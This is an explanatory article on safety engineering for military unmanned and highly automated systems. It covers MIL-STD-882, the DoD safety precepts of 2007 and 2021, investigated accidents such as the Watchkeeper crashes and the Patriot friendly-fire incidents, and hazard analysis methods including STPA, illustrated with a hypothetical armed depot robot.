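# Safety engineering for unmanned systems: hazard analysis, autonomy levels and the safety case for an armed robot

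## What are the safety precepts for unmanned systems, and where do they come from?

An unmanned system consists of a vehicle or device with no operator aboard, its control station and the links between them. Armed forces use these systems on land, at sea and in the air to watch an area, clear mines, dispose of bombs and carry supplies, and some are armed. System safety engineers work out how a machine could unintentionally kill, injure or destroy, and reduce that risk to a level that a responsible official will accept. In the United States, their work is based on MIL-STD-882, a standard for all military equipment. In 2007 the Department of Defense added broad objectives specifically for unmanned systems, called safety precepts.

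A hypothetical robot can illustrate the precepts. It runs on tracks, carries cameras, a radio link and a machine gun, and patrols the perimeter of a military depot. Soldiers patrolling the same fence in an armoured car would see a repairman on the wrong side of the wire, smell a burning cable, and hold their fire when something looked odd. Much of a crewed vehicle's safety depends on what its crew notice and do, which the designer never has to specify. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) notes that a human operator may be the last safeguard against a mishap in a manned system, and that an unmanned system may have no such person. Its example is a weapon heading for a target that is no longer hostile, a change that a human could have recognised. The depot robot's engineers must find a substitute for each of these human safeguards, in a camera,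 a radio message or a line of code, and then produce evidence that the substitute works.

Removing the crew also creates new hazards. Designers may choose hydraulics or powerful radio emitters because few people will be near the machine. People who recover the robot after an incident may encounter contaminated tracks or an explosive that an intruder has attached. The remote operator's attention is also limited, and in 2007 the Department of Defense knew of no quantified data on how many unmanned systems one person could operate.

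### Hazard, mishap and risk

A mishap is an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of property, or damage to the environment. Harm that a force intends to inflict on an enemy is not a mishap. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

Engineers judge whether a state is safe by what the system is doing at the time. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of armed weapons, which are unsafe during logistics but safe to everyone except the enemy during an engagement. If the robot is in its maintenance shed with the gun's firing circuit live, the live circuit close to people is the hazard, and a mechanic being shot is the mishap. The same live circuit may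 be acceptable when the robot is at the fence facing an armed attacker.

The standard behind this vocabulary is MIL-STD-882, whose first edition Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, dated to July 1969. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, divided the standard's process into eight elements. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, choose measures to reduce it, apply them, verify that they worked, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and manage that risk for the rest of the system's life.

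The assessment step rates each hazard on a grid of severity and probability. Severity has four categories, and a mishap that kills anyone is in the highest. Probability ranges from "frequent" to "improbable", which Gill described as less than one in a million. There is a further level for hazards that no longer exist.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
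| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose the engineers rate the probability of a fatal shot in the shed as "occasional", which makes the risk High. A written rule and a training course might lower the probability to "remote", but the risk would still be Serious. A switch that cuts power to the gun whenever the robot leaves its patrol route might lower it to "improbable", making the risk Medium. No cell in the catastrophic column is Low. The engineers can't make a bullet less lethal, so they can reduce only the probability of a fatal shot, unless they eliminate the hazard by removing the gun before the robot enters the shed.

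The standard also sets an order of precedence for remedies. In the 1993 edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, designing for minimum risk came first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. The 2012 edition keeps that order and puts eliminating the hazard through design at the top. Procedures rank last because they work only as long as people remember them, and a tired mechanic may forget. In 2021 the Department of Defense added that safety problems found after a system enters service usually lead to new procedures, which often limit what the system can do, and that programmes should treat such procedures as a last resort.

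The grid has two weaknesses that matter for unmanned systems. Engineers can count how often a switch fails, but they have no comparable record for decisions software makes in situations nobody has tested. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by its control over a hazard instead of its probability of failure. The same risk can also get different labels in different organisations, because each may tailor the grid. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the US Air Force combines the standard's Medium and Low levels into a single Low level, which a squadron commander or director can approve. The robot's improbable fatal shot would count as Low there.

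### The guide of 2007

MIL-STD-882 covers how to handle a hazard once engineers have found it, but includes little about which hazards the absence of a crew creates. According to Demmick's *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, the effort to fill this gap began in fiscal year 2005, when the Pentagon's coordinator for ground robots asked the Navy for common safety guidance for all ground robot projects. In October 2005 the Navy briefed a Pentagon safety task force, which extended the work to air and sea systems. About 80 specialists from the four services, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, industry and universities worked in six groups: precept development, weapons control, situational awareness, command and control, states and modes, and definitions. They held three workshops between March and June 2006, the first attended by 300 people. The resulting guide is dated 27 June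 2007.

Nobody had written joint guidance before because the services had not needed to agree. Erwin reported in *No accidents* that, according to the Department at the time, each service had its own safety standards, so a system used by both the Army and the Air Force went through two separate evaluations. Individual services had developed most of the unmanned vehicles then in operation, more than 3,000 of them in Iraq. The Department expected more joint programmes and wanted one set of expectations for them, partly to save money.

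The drafters produced 30 precepts, of which 6 were programmatic, 5 operational and 19 for design. They then compared them with more than 115 existing policies, standards and best-practice documents. Department-wide policy fully covered four precepts, and the services' own policies fully covered only one of those four. Twelve precepts appeared in neither. Some of the twelve look elementary. For example, people must treat an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified a safe state, and the system must obey only valid commands from whoever has authority over it and let that person abort.

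The drafters also starred the 22 of the 30 precepts that applied to crewed systems too. Most of the first list was thus general weapon-safety practice, restated for machines to which it had often not been applied. Of the eight precepts without a star, one requires programmes to review their compliance with the precepts. The other seven cover adequate mission information, a verified state, valid commands, contingencies and safe recovery, which is roughly what a crew would have provided.

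The guide's 2007 definition required that a system be "designed to return or be recoverable", and it excluded missiles, rockets, their submunitions and artillery by name. The recovery condition probably explains the exclusion. The Department of Defense built its operational precepts around the facts that nobody is aboard and that somebody has to recover the machine, and a missile never returns to a maintenance crew. However, the definition included "unattended munitions", which need not come back either.

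### The rewrite of 2021

By 2018 the drafters thought that autonomy had outgrown the list. Demmick and Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, presented a draft revision and pointed to a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a body that advises the Pentagon, on the need for policy on autonomy to keep evolving. They named six critical gaps where they saw no meaningful safety guidance or policy at all:

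- diverging and missing definitions
- controls on whoever or whatever has authority over the system
- flexible autonomy, meaning autonomous behaviours that people can switch on or off after deployment without reprogramming
- fail-safe autonomy
- verification and validation of autonomous functions, that is, checking that a function meets its specification and that the specification meets the need
- artificial intelligence

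They also reported that AI was advancing faster than expected "and with less safety assurance", and that the methods for reducing its risks were immature at best.

The new guide is dated August 2021, and officials signed it that November. The Department of Defense announced it in January 2022 with *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). The guide has 36 precepts, in the same three kinds as before.

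The 9 programmatic safety precepts (PSPs) are for the managers who buy and maintain the system. Under PSP-4, for instance, they assess every reused or off-the-shelf part for safety within the new system, so a gun mount with a good safety record on a crewed truck would need to be reassessed before it went on the depot robot. The 12 operational safety precepts (OSPs) govern use. Under OSP-4, the crew of the control station loads and energises the gun as late as possible. The 15 design safety precepts (DSPs) guide the engineers. An operational precept often creates the need for a design precept. For example, an operator should be able to abort a mission (OSP-10), so the machine needs an abort function that leads to a safe state (DSP-8).

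Five example mishaps stand behind the list. For the depot robot they would look like this:

| Example mishap | At the depot |
|---|---|
| Unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance | The robot leaves its route and drives into the car park |
| Inadvertent firing or release of weapons | The gun fires during a software update |
| Engagement of unintended targets | The gun fires at the repairman at the fence |
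| Damage to the system from its own weapon | A burst hits the robot's own camera mast |
| Vehicle collision | The robot runs into a fuel truck |

The 2007 guide listed nine mishaps. The new guide drops personnel injury, equipment damage, environmental damage and vehicle loss, which are consequences of a mishap more than kinds of mishap. For environmental damage, it refers programmes to each service's policies. The shorter list is better for analysis because a hazard that ends in a collision no longer has to be listed under collision, injury and vehicle loss at once.

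It is unclear how well the rewrite closed the six gaps. Demmick and Fornoff's slides list "filled critical gaps in AI, Autonomy, V&V" among its achievements, but the Department of Defense was more modest in the final text. It placed an accepted process for verifying and validating AI outside the guide's scope, and warned that the analysis tasks that had been sufficient for software until then were likely to become insufficient for autonomous functions. In the meantime, the guide offers ways to contain the risk. PSP-9 covers the safe use of software that behaves unpredictably, and at "deterministic checkpoints" a person or simple, verifiable software reviews the complex software's planned actions.

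### What the new list added, dropped and softened

The operational precepts grew the most, from 5 to 12. All seven additions concern how a person and a machine that can act by itself divide the work: knowing when autonomous behaviour is in use, setting alternative recovery points, consenting to weapon release, taking control, aborting, switching off learning, and handing control from one operator to another. Five programmatic precepts are also new. Under one of them, PSP-5, the programme office makes sure that the system cannot subvert an authorised human command.

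The terminology changed accordingly. In 2007, "authorized entity" meant whoever or whatever directed the system. The 2021 guide splits that role between a command entity, always a human, who can grant and withdraw control, and a control entity, which may be a human or software. If software steers the depot robot along the fence, the software is the control entity, and an officer, as the command entity, must still be able to withdraw its control.

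| Subject | 2007 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "shall" in 28 of 30 precepts | "should" in all 36 |
| Firing command | Two independent, validated messages in sequence (DSP-15) | Human consent, or control-entity consent under criteria the operator set or verified (OSP-8) |
| Loss of the command link | Go to a predetermined, expected state (DSP-14) | No separate precept; go to a preconfigured safe state after a safety-significant failure (DSP-11) |
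| Safety-critical software | Only required and intended functions (DSP-9) | Appropriate physical and functional partitioning (DSP-9) |
| Recovery | Ensure safe recovery (DSP-17) | Design for safe recovery if recovery is intended (DSP-12) |
| Newly learned behaviour | None | No effect on safety functions before validation (DSP-13) |
| Targets for autonomous engagement | None | Only targets that an authorised human has predefined (DSP-14) |

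Several older design precepts have no counterpart in the new numbered list, including those on hazardous materials, test range compatibility, and showing the operator which weapon is about to fire. The change to recovery accompanies a broader definition of an unmanned system in the 2021 glossary, which no longer requires that a system be recoverable and no longer excludes missiles.

The software row is the most revealing. A designer can promise that a program contains only required and intended functions when people wrote each function to a specification. But a function that a machine learned from experience may have no specification to verify, as the Department of Defense noted in 2021. The drafters seem to have dropped a demand that learned software could not meet and asked instead that the software be contained.

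The change from "shall" to "should" matters less than it appears to, because a note in the 2007 guide had already explained that the document was only a guide and that the two verbs marked degrees of concern. The added qualifiers weaken the precepts more. In the 2018 draft of Demmick and Fornoff, the operator "must have the ability" to end the mission and "shall take full control" on noticing unsafe behaviour. In the published version, the operator should be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible" and to abort "if appropriate and feasible". Some exception is reasonable, because an underwater robot out of radio contact cannot receive an abort command. A programme would find it hard to justify the same exception for the depot robot, which drives round a fence. The explanatory text for PSP-5 still prohibits the system from overriding human control, or a request to regain it, under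 any circumstances.

### What force the precepts have

A precept sets an objective and leaves the solution to the programme. Under the 2021 guide, each programme may tailor the list and should add its own precepts as hazards emerge. The programme should document its compliance and every deviation, with an engineering rationale, and the official with authority to accept risk should review and approve any added risk. Under PSP-3, the first such approval comes at the first major programme review, and the tailored set then becomes the baseline for later reviews. If the depot programme wanted to let the robot move with its gun energised all day, contrary to OSP-4, its engineers would have to justify the deviation in writing, rate the added risk on the matrix, and get that official's approval.

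These duties are recommendations. Binding obligations come from MIL-STD-882E, where a contract invokes it, and from DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the guide does not change. Senior officials can still press programmes to follow a guide. In July 2007, according to Demmick, the under secretary for acquisition made the precepts a special-interest item in reviews of the largest programmes, and Erwin reported that joint programmes would have to comply before the acquisition office approved them. That pressure works only on programmes that go through the reviews early enough. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2021 that many unmanned systems began as prototypes and went to the field early, because troops valued them, without an effective safety programme.

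### Revisions since 2021

MIL-STD-882E has changed once. In August 2022 the Secretary of Defense approved an action plan on civilian harm, which required an update to the standard so that safety reviews of future weapons would consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. Hales (2023) described the resulting Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. Change 1 adds civilian harm to the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements that a programme must identify and pass down to its suppliers. The other edits Hales listed were minor.

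A full revision of MIL-STD-882E has moved slowly. Federal agencies must use outside standards where practical, so a joint working group first looked for a replacement. It identified 31 candidates, set ten essential criteria, and found one standard worth a full evaluation. In December 2022 it rejected that standard, which, among other faults, did not require approval of a risk before people were exposed to it. The group then turned to the shortcomings of MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, counted 62 gaps and described a successor, MIL-STD-882F, which the Air Force would prepare in increments if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council agreed. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still listed that version as active and most current.

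## What has gone wrong with unmanned and highly automated systems?

The 2021 guide gives its five example mishaps as short labels, such as inadvertent firing or engagement of unintended targets. Official investigations of real accidents show the chains of events that led to them. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers. Between 2014 and 2018 Britain's Watchkeeper surveillance drone programme lost five aircraft. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Only Watchkeeper was unmanned, but the crews of the gun and the missile batteries relied on machinery to hold the aim or classify targets.

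### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm gun killed nine people and injured 15 at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. The country's defence minister described the accident in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight of these guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and all facing the same way. In the gun's electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within preset boundaries, but the crews were using the manual mode, in which they sight the gun and clamp it in position. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the line.

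A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigated separately, and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that both inquiries ruled out negligence and a software fault.

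These findings establish fairly well which part broke and let the gun come loose, but not whether a missing barrier also contributed. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to lack its end-stops, which limit how far it can turn. In his view they would have blocked the swing and cut the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems, so he was sure that someone had been negligent. He was relying on the information available at the time, and the official findings, as reported, don't address his claim. The length of the burst is also uncertain. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, but Engelbrecht reports that he told the National Assembly the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. When Lekota announced the findings in January 2008, the board had not finished its inquiry, and prosecutors were still expected to order a public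 inquest.

Two days before the accident, another battery had completed the same exercise with no sign of danger, though each of its eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds. On the depot robot, a steel stop could keep the gun from turning towards the buildings even if its motor, gearbox or software failed. The engineers would have to check after every repair that the stop was still in place.

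### Watchkeeper and the ground

Watchkeeper is a British Army drone with a wingspan of almost 11 metres. Its onboard computer flies it from take-off to landing, and the crew in the ground station control it only by sending commands. In three of its five crashes, the computer was wrong about whether the aircraft was on the ground.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how the computer detected a landing. A prototype had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Thales UK, the main contractor, removed it because such switches had sometimes failed on an earlier drone, and because the Army wanted to use rough landing strips that could damage them. Software replaced the switch. It registered a touchdown when three conditions held:

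- the aircraft was in a landing mode
- a laser altimeter had measured a height below 1 metre, which opened a short time window
- the difference between vertical acceleration and pitch rate exceeded a threshold

The third condition reflects a normal landing, in which the main wheels hit the runway, briefly increasing the acceleration, and then the nose drops as the front wheel comes down. After also checking for a bounce, the computer moved the tail surfaces to press the front wheel onto the runway so that it could steer. The same command in the air would put the aircraft into a dive.

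Watchkeeper WK031, an unmanned aircraft, crashed near Aberporth in Wales on 16 October 2014. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, the system registered a landing during the final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. The Army resumed flying in March 2015 and lost WK006 that November at Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire.

WK006 returned in fog, with cloud below 100 feet and visibility of 200 metres. The radar equipment that normally guides the landing had failed, so the aircraft relied on satellite and inertial navigation. The computer abandoned two approaches. Before the third, the crew selected Master Override, which makes the aircraft continue landing despite any automatic abort condition. At 23 feet the tail surfaces moved, the nose dropped to about 35 degrees below the horizontal, and the aircraft hit the runway. Nobody was hurt.

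The landing logic suggests a possible explanation. If the computer detected a laser altimeter fault late in an approach under Master Override, it stopped using both altimeters and opened the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1. WK006 was at about 7 metres. At that height the aircraft was due to begin levelling out, which changes its acceleration and pitch. Cloud was already known to cause false warnings that the ground was close. If cloud disturbed the altimeters on the last approach, the software could have registered a touchdown in mid-air and responded as it was designed to after a real one.

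This would be a fault in the requirement. The designers had sensibly widened the window to allow for errors in satellite-based height readings, but this removed a condition that kept the software from registering a landing too early. The aircraft still had a mechanical switch on its nose gear that prevented the laser and radar payloads from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to detect a landing.

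In 2018 another aircraft, WK050, had the opposite problem. Forces News reported that it landed beyond its intended touchdown point and that the computer did not register the landing. The Defence Safety Authority described landing logic in which an abort before the landing roll makes the aircraft take off again. WK050 aborted automatically near the end of the runway, powered up its engine and climbed. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree. If the pilot had left the engine running, the aircraft could have completed its automatic go-around and tried to land again. The pilot's decision was the final step leading to the crash, but the pilot of a drone that takes off again just after landing has little time to work out whether it is malfunctioning or following its program.

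The two crashes of 2017 began differently. On 3 February, WK042 was testing an ice detection system in bad weather when moisture collected in one of the probes that measure airspeed. According to Cambrian News, investigators concluded that the moisture caused the automated flight systems to malfunction, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea. The Watchkeeper design included two such probes, of different makes, but this redundancy did not prevent the crash. On 24 March, WK043 crashed 20 minutes into a training flight in fair weather. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* attributed the crash to a computer failure and inadequate training.

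After the 2017 crashes, Janes reported, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for making it too complex for its crews. The abort settings on WK006 support the second criticism. Crews could override about ten kinds of abort individually, and the inquiry noted that two of the overrides, for ground proximity and altitude deviation, were known to be swapped.

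### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army missile system that protects troops and bases from aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the object, and the crew decides whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

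On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew challenged the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a coded question to be answered with a coded reply, but no reply came. With about a minute to decide, the crew followed the rules of engagement and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

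The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. Only one was a failed component, the Tornado's IFF, whose fault was most likely in its power supply. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

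The other factors had more to do with how people had designed, equipped and organised the defence. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

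In April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US military investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Adding people to a decision doesn't add independent checks if they all make the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. At that ratio, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If Patriot had wrongly classed one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have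 produced about 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control. More control will help only if operators have the skill and information to use it. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". The Board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed.

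On 22 December 2024, the US Navy ship Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group during an attack from Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy's investigation described a cascading series of problems, much as the British inquiry had two decades earlier.

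### Causes that a search for broken parts would miss

In a traditional component-failure analysis, engineers work out what happens if each part of a system breaks. This would be useful for the Lohatla gun, but it would miss much of what went wrong elsewhere.

| Cause | Examples | Would a component-failure analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Broken connection in the gun; faulty IFF on the Tornado; moisture in Watchkeeper's airspeed probe | Yes, if it covers that failure |
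| Correct software, wrong requirement | Patriot's broad missile criteria; probably Watchkeeper's wider touchdown window | No, because the software does what its designers specified |
| Misperception | Friendly aircraft classed as missiles | Only if a faulty sensor causes it |
| Operator overload | A minute to identify the Tornado | No, unless the analysts treat the crew's task as part of the system |
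| Loss of link | The Patriot battery's missing communications equipment | Partly: it covers a broken radio more readily than one that never arrived |

One accident can belong in several rows. The British inquiry concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the Tornado's destruction, so one could reasonably call the cause a component failure. But all equipment eventually fails, and other factors determined whether this failure would be fatal. With narrower missile criteria, or a crew who had a fuller picture of the sky, the same fault might have caused only an unexplained blip on a screen.

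If the depot robot fired at a repairman because its software classified his long wrench as a rifle, its engineers might find every camera, cable and processor working. They would need to look for hazards in the classification rule, where the robot applies it, and how long the operator has to object.

### What an accident rate can hide

An accident rate depends heavily on its denominator. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000. It also engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 targets were friendly aircraft. The first figure describes the risk to an average sortie, and the second is a better guide to how far an operator could trust a decision to fire. Neither predicts how the system would perform in a war with more enemy missiles or fewer friendly aircraft.

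Air forces often express accident rates per flight hour. This makes some sense for a drone, because a serious failure at any point in a flight can bring it down, but it works less well for an armed robot on the ground. If the depot robot patrols for 8,000 hours a year, meets a repairman at the fence 20 times, and wrongly shoots one, its rate is one shooting per 8,000 hours, or one per 20 encounters. Patrolling an empty fence for more hours would lower the first rate without making the robot any safer for repairmen.

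At sea, a drone boat's collision risk similarly depends on how many other vessels it meets, and it may meet more in an hour in a harbour than in a day in open water. A low accident rate for large military drones is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a ground robot or a boat. A rate per flight hour also does not measure whether a machine chooses its targets correctly, because an aircraft can fire at the wrong person and land undamaged.

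## How are the hazards of a machine's own decisions found?

Engineers look for hazards in a new robot while it is still being designed. They have long used three methods: functional hazard analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, and fault trees. All three start from the idea that something stops working as intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, also covers accidents in which every part worked as intended.

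One function of the depot robot illustrates the difference. When someone approaches the fence, the robot's software labels that person "armed intruder", "no threat" or "unsure". It sends the label and the camera picture to the operator, who decides whether to fire.

### Functional hazard analysis

An engineer can begin a functional hazard analysis before anyone has chosen a camera or written any code, because the analysis requires only a list of what the system is supposed to do. For each function, the engineer considers what would happen if it were absent, wrong, mistimed or active when not needed, then rates the worst credible result on the MIL-STD-882E severity scale.

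| Deviation | At the fence | Worst credible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | The software does not react to a man climbing the fence | A guard walks into an armed attacker | Catastrophic |
| Label too severe | A repairman with a long wrench becomes an "armed intruder" | The operator shoots him | Catastrophic |
| Label too mild | An attacker with a rifle becomes "no threat" | The operator sends a guard to meet him | Catastrophic |
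| Late label | The label arrives after the attacker has left and a soldier has taken his place | The operator shoots the soldier | Catastrophic |
| Label when none is needed | The software labels a mechanic in the shed "armed intruder" | The operator wastes time on a false alarm | Negligible |

The table shows that the classifier is a safety-significant function. In 2021 the Department of Defense recommended a detailed analysis of this kind before a programme puts AI into a system, so that engineers can confine learned behaviour to conditions they know to be safe. However, the table doesn't explain why the software would mistake a wrench for a rifle. It also depends on a sound specification. If the specification defines anyone carrying a long metal object as armed, an engineer may not count the repairman's label as a deviation.

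### Failure modes and fault trees

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes failure modes and effects analysis as a bottom-up process. Engineers set the scope, list the ways each component can fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and chance of detection, and combine the scores into a risk priority number.

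Engineers usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A short circuit that can fire the robot's gun might score 10, 2 and 3, giving 60. A sticky wiper on the camera housing might score 4, 6 and 4, giving 96. The wiper would rank above a fault that can kill someone, so engineers should not rank lethal hazards by this number alone.

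A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Bell Labs developed the technique in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Engineers put the accident at the top, identify the events that could cause it, join them with AND and OR gates, and break each one down until they reach basic events. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the accident. If a set contains only one event, a single failure can cause the accident.

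Suppose the accident is the gun shooting a repairman. One cut set contains three events: the software mislabels him, the operator accepts the label, and the gun is live. Say the software mislabels one repairman in 1,000, an operator misjudges one picture in 100, and the gun is always live. If the two errors were independent, multiplying their rates would give one shooting for every 100,000 repairmen who come to the fence. They aren't independent, because the operator sees a picture already labelled "armed intruder". If operators accept nine in ten of these wrong labels, the rate is about one in 1,100, which is 90 times higher.

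Independence is one of several assumptions behind these methods. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists others: components behave the same alone as inside the system, feedback loops do not affect them, and failures follow a statistical pattern. Leveson, who developed STPA, and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical equipment, but argue that software and people do not fail according to a probability distribution.

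### When nothing breaks

An analysis of failed parts can miss hazards like the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. The sensitive touchdown sensors on the spacecraft's legs produced false signals when the legs deployed, and the software requirements did not mention this. Engineers had also started the landing software early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

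*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the accident as a chain of causes. False feedback gave the controller a wrong process model (its internal picture of the situation). That model led to an unsafe command, which caused the crash. The sensors, software and engines all behaved as designed, as the landing software probably did in the Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down.

A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguishes reliability from safety. A robot that often fails to start is unreliable but may harm nobody, while one that labels every person carrying a long tool an "armed intruder" is reliable but very dangerous. Failure modes analysis covers unreliable equipment whether or not it is dangerous, and fault trees cover failures that lead to accidents. STPA covers those dangerous failures and also dangerous behaviour that involves no failure.

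### STPA at the fence

In STPA, analysts treat safety as a problem of control, and look for the conditions under which a person or a program would give a dangerous command. They begin with the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything that the people with a stake in the system value, including the success of the mission. Two are enough for the depot:

- L-1: the robot kills or injures someone whom the operators did not intend to target
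- L-2: an attacker gets into the depot because nobody stopped him

L-2 belongs on the list because a robot that labelled everybody "no threat" would help to prevent L-1 but would be useless as a guard. Each loss then leads to a hazard, which in STPA is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst circumstances:

- H-1: the robot is ready to fire and aimed at a person who is not an authorised target
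- H-2: an armed attacker is at the fence and the depot is not responding

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep this list to about seven to ten entries and not to name components in it. A team that listed "camera failure" would stop looking for ways a working camera could contribute to a shooting.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. At the depot, an officer directs the operator, the operator commands the robot's software, and the software moves the tracks and the gun. Commands run down the diagram, and feedback, such as the camera picture and the label, runs up. The diagram alone can reveal a gap. Here, the maintenance office knows who is repairing the fence today, but no arrow connects it to the operator.

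The analysts then take each command in turn and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the operator's command to fire, they might write:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator does not fire while an attacker is shooting at a guard | H-2 |
| Given when unsafe | The operator fires while the robot is aiming at a repairman | H-1 |
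| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator fires after the attacker has surrendered | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator keeps firing after a guard has run into the line of fire | H-1 |

Every entry includes a context, because analysts can't judge whether a command to fire is safe without specifying who is in front of the gun.

In the last step, the analysts work backwards from each entry to loss scenarios, which explain how it could come about. They might find three for the repairman:

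- The training images included few people carrying tools at dusk, so the software labels him "armed intruder" and the operator trusts the label.
- The label describes an attacker who has already fled, but it reaches the operator late and appears over the repairman.
- The maintenance office scheduled the repair but had no way to tell the operator.

They also look for scenarios in which the command is correct and something goes wrong afterwards. For instance, the operator decides not to fire and a short circuit fires the gun anyway. A failure modes analysis would find that one too. From the three scenarios above, the team could derive three safety requirements:

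1. The software must show "unsure" when the light, distance or posture falls outside the conditions in which the team tested it.
2. Every label must carry the time of its image, and the console must block the command to fire when the image is older than a set limit.
3. The maintenance office must register each repair before work starts, and the console must mark that stretch of fence as occupied.

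The team would still have to check these requirements against H-2. If the radio link slows down during a real attack, the second requirement could prevent the operator from defending a guard. The first requirement is also harder to meet than it looks, because the software has to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar.

### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, their method, STPA, found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often at much lower cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested part of this claim at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students, in three groups of seven, who analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system. They timed the students' work and counted the different software safety requirements the students found with each method.

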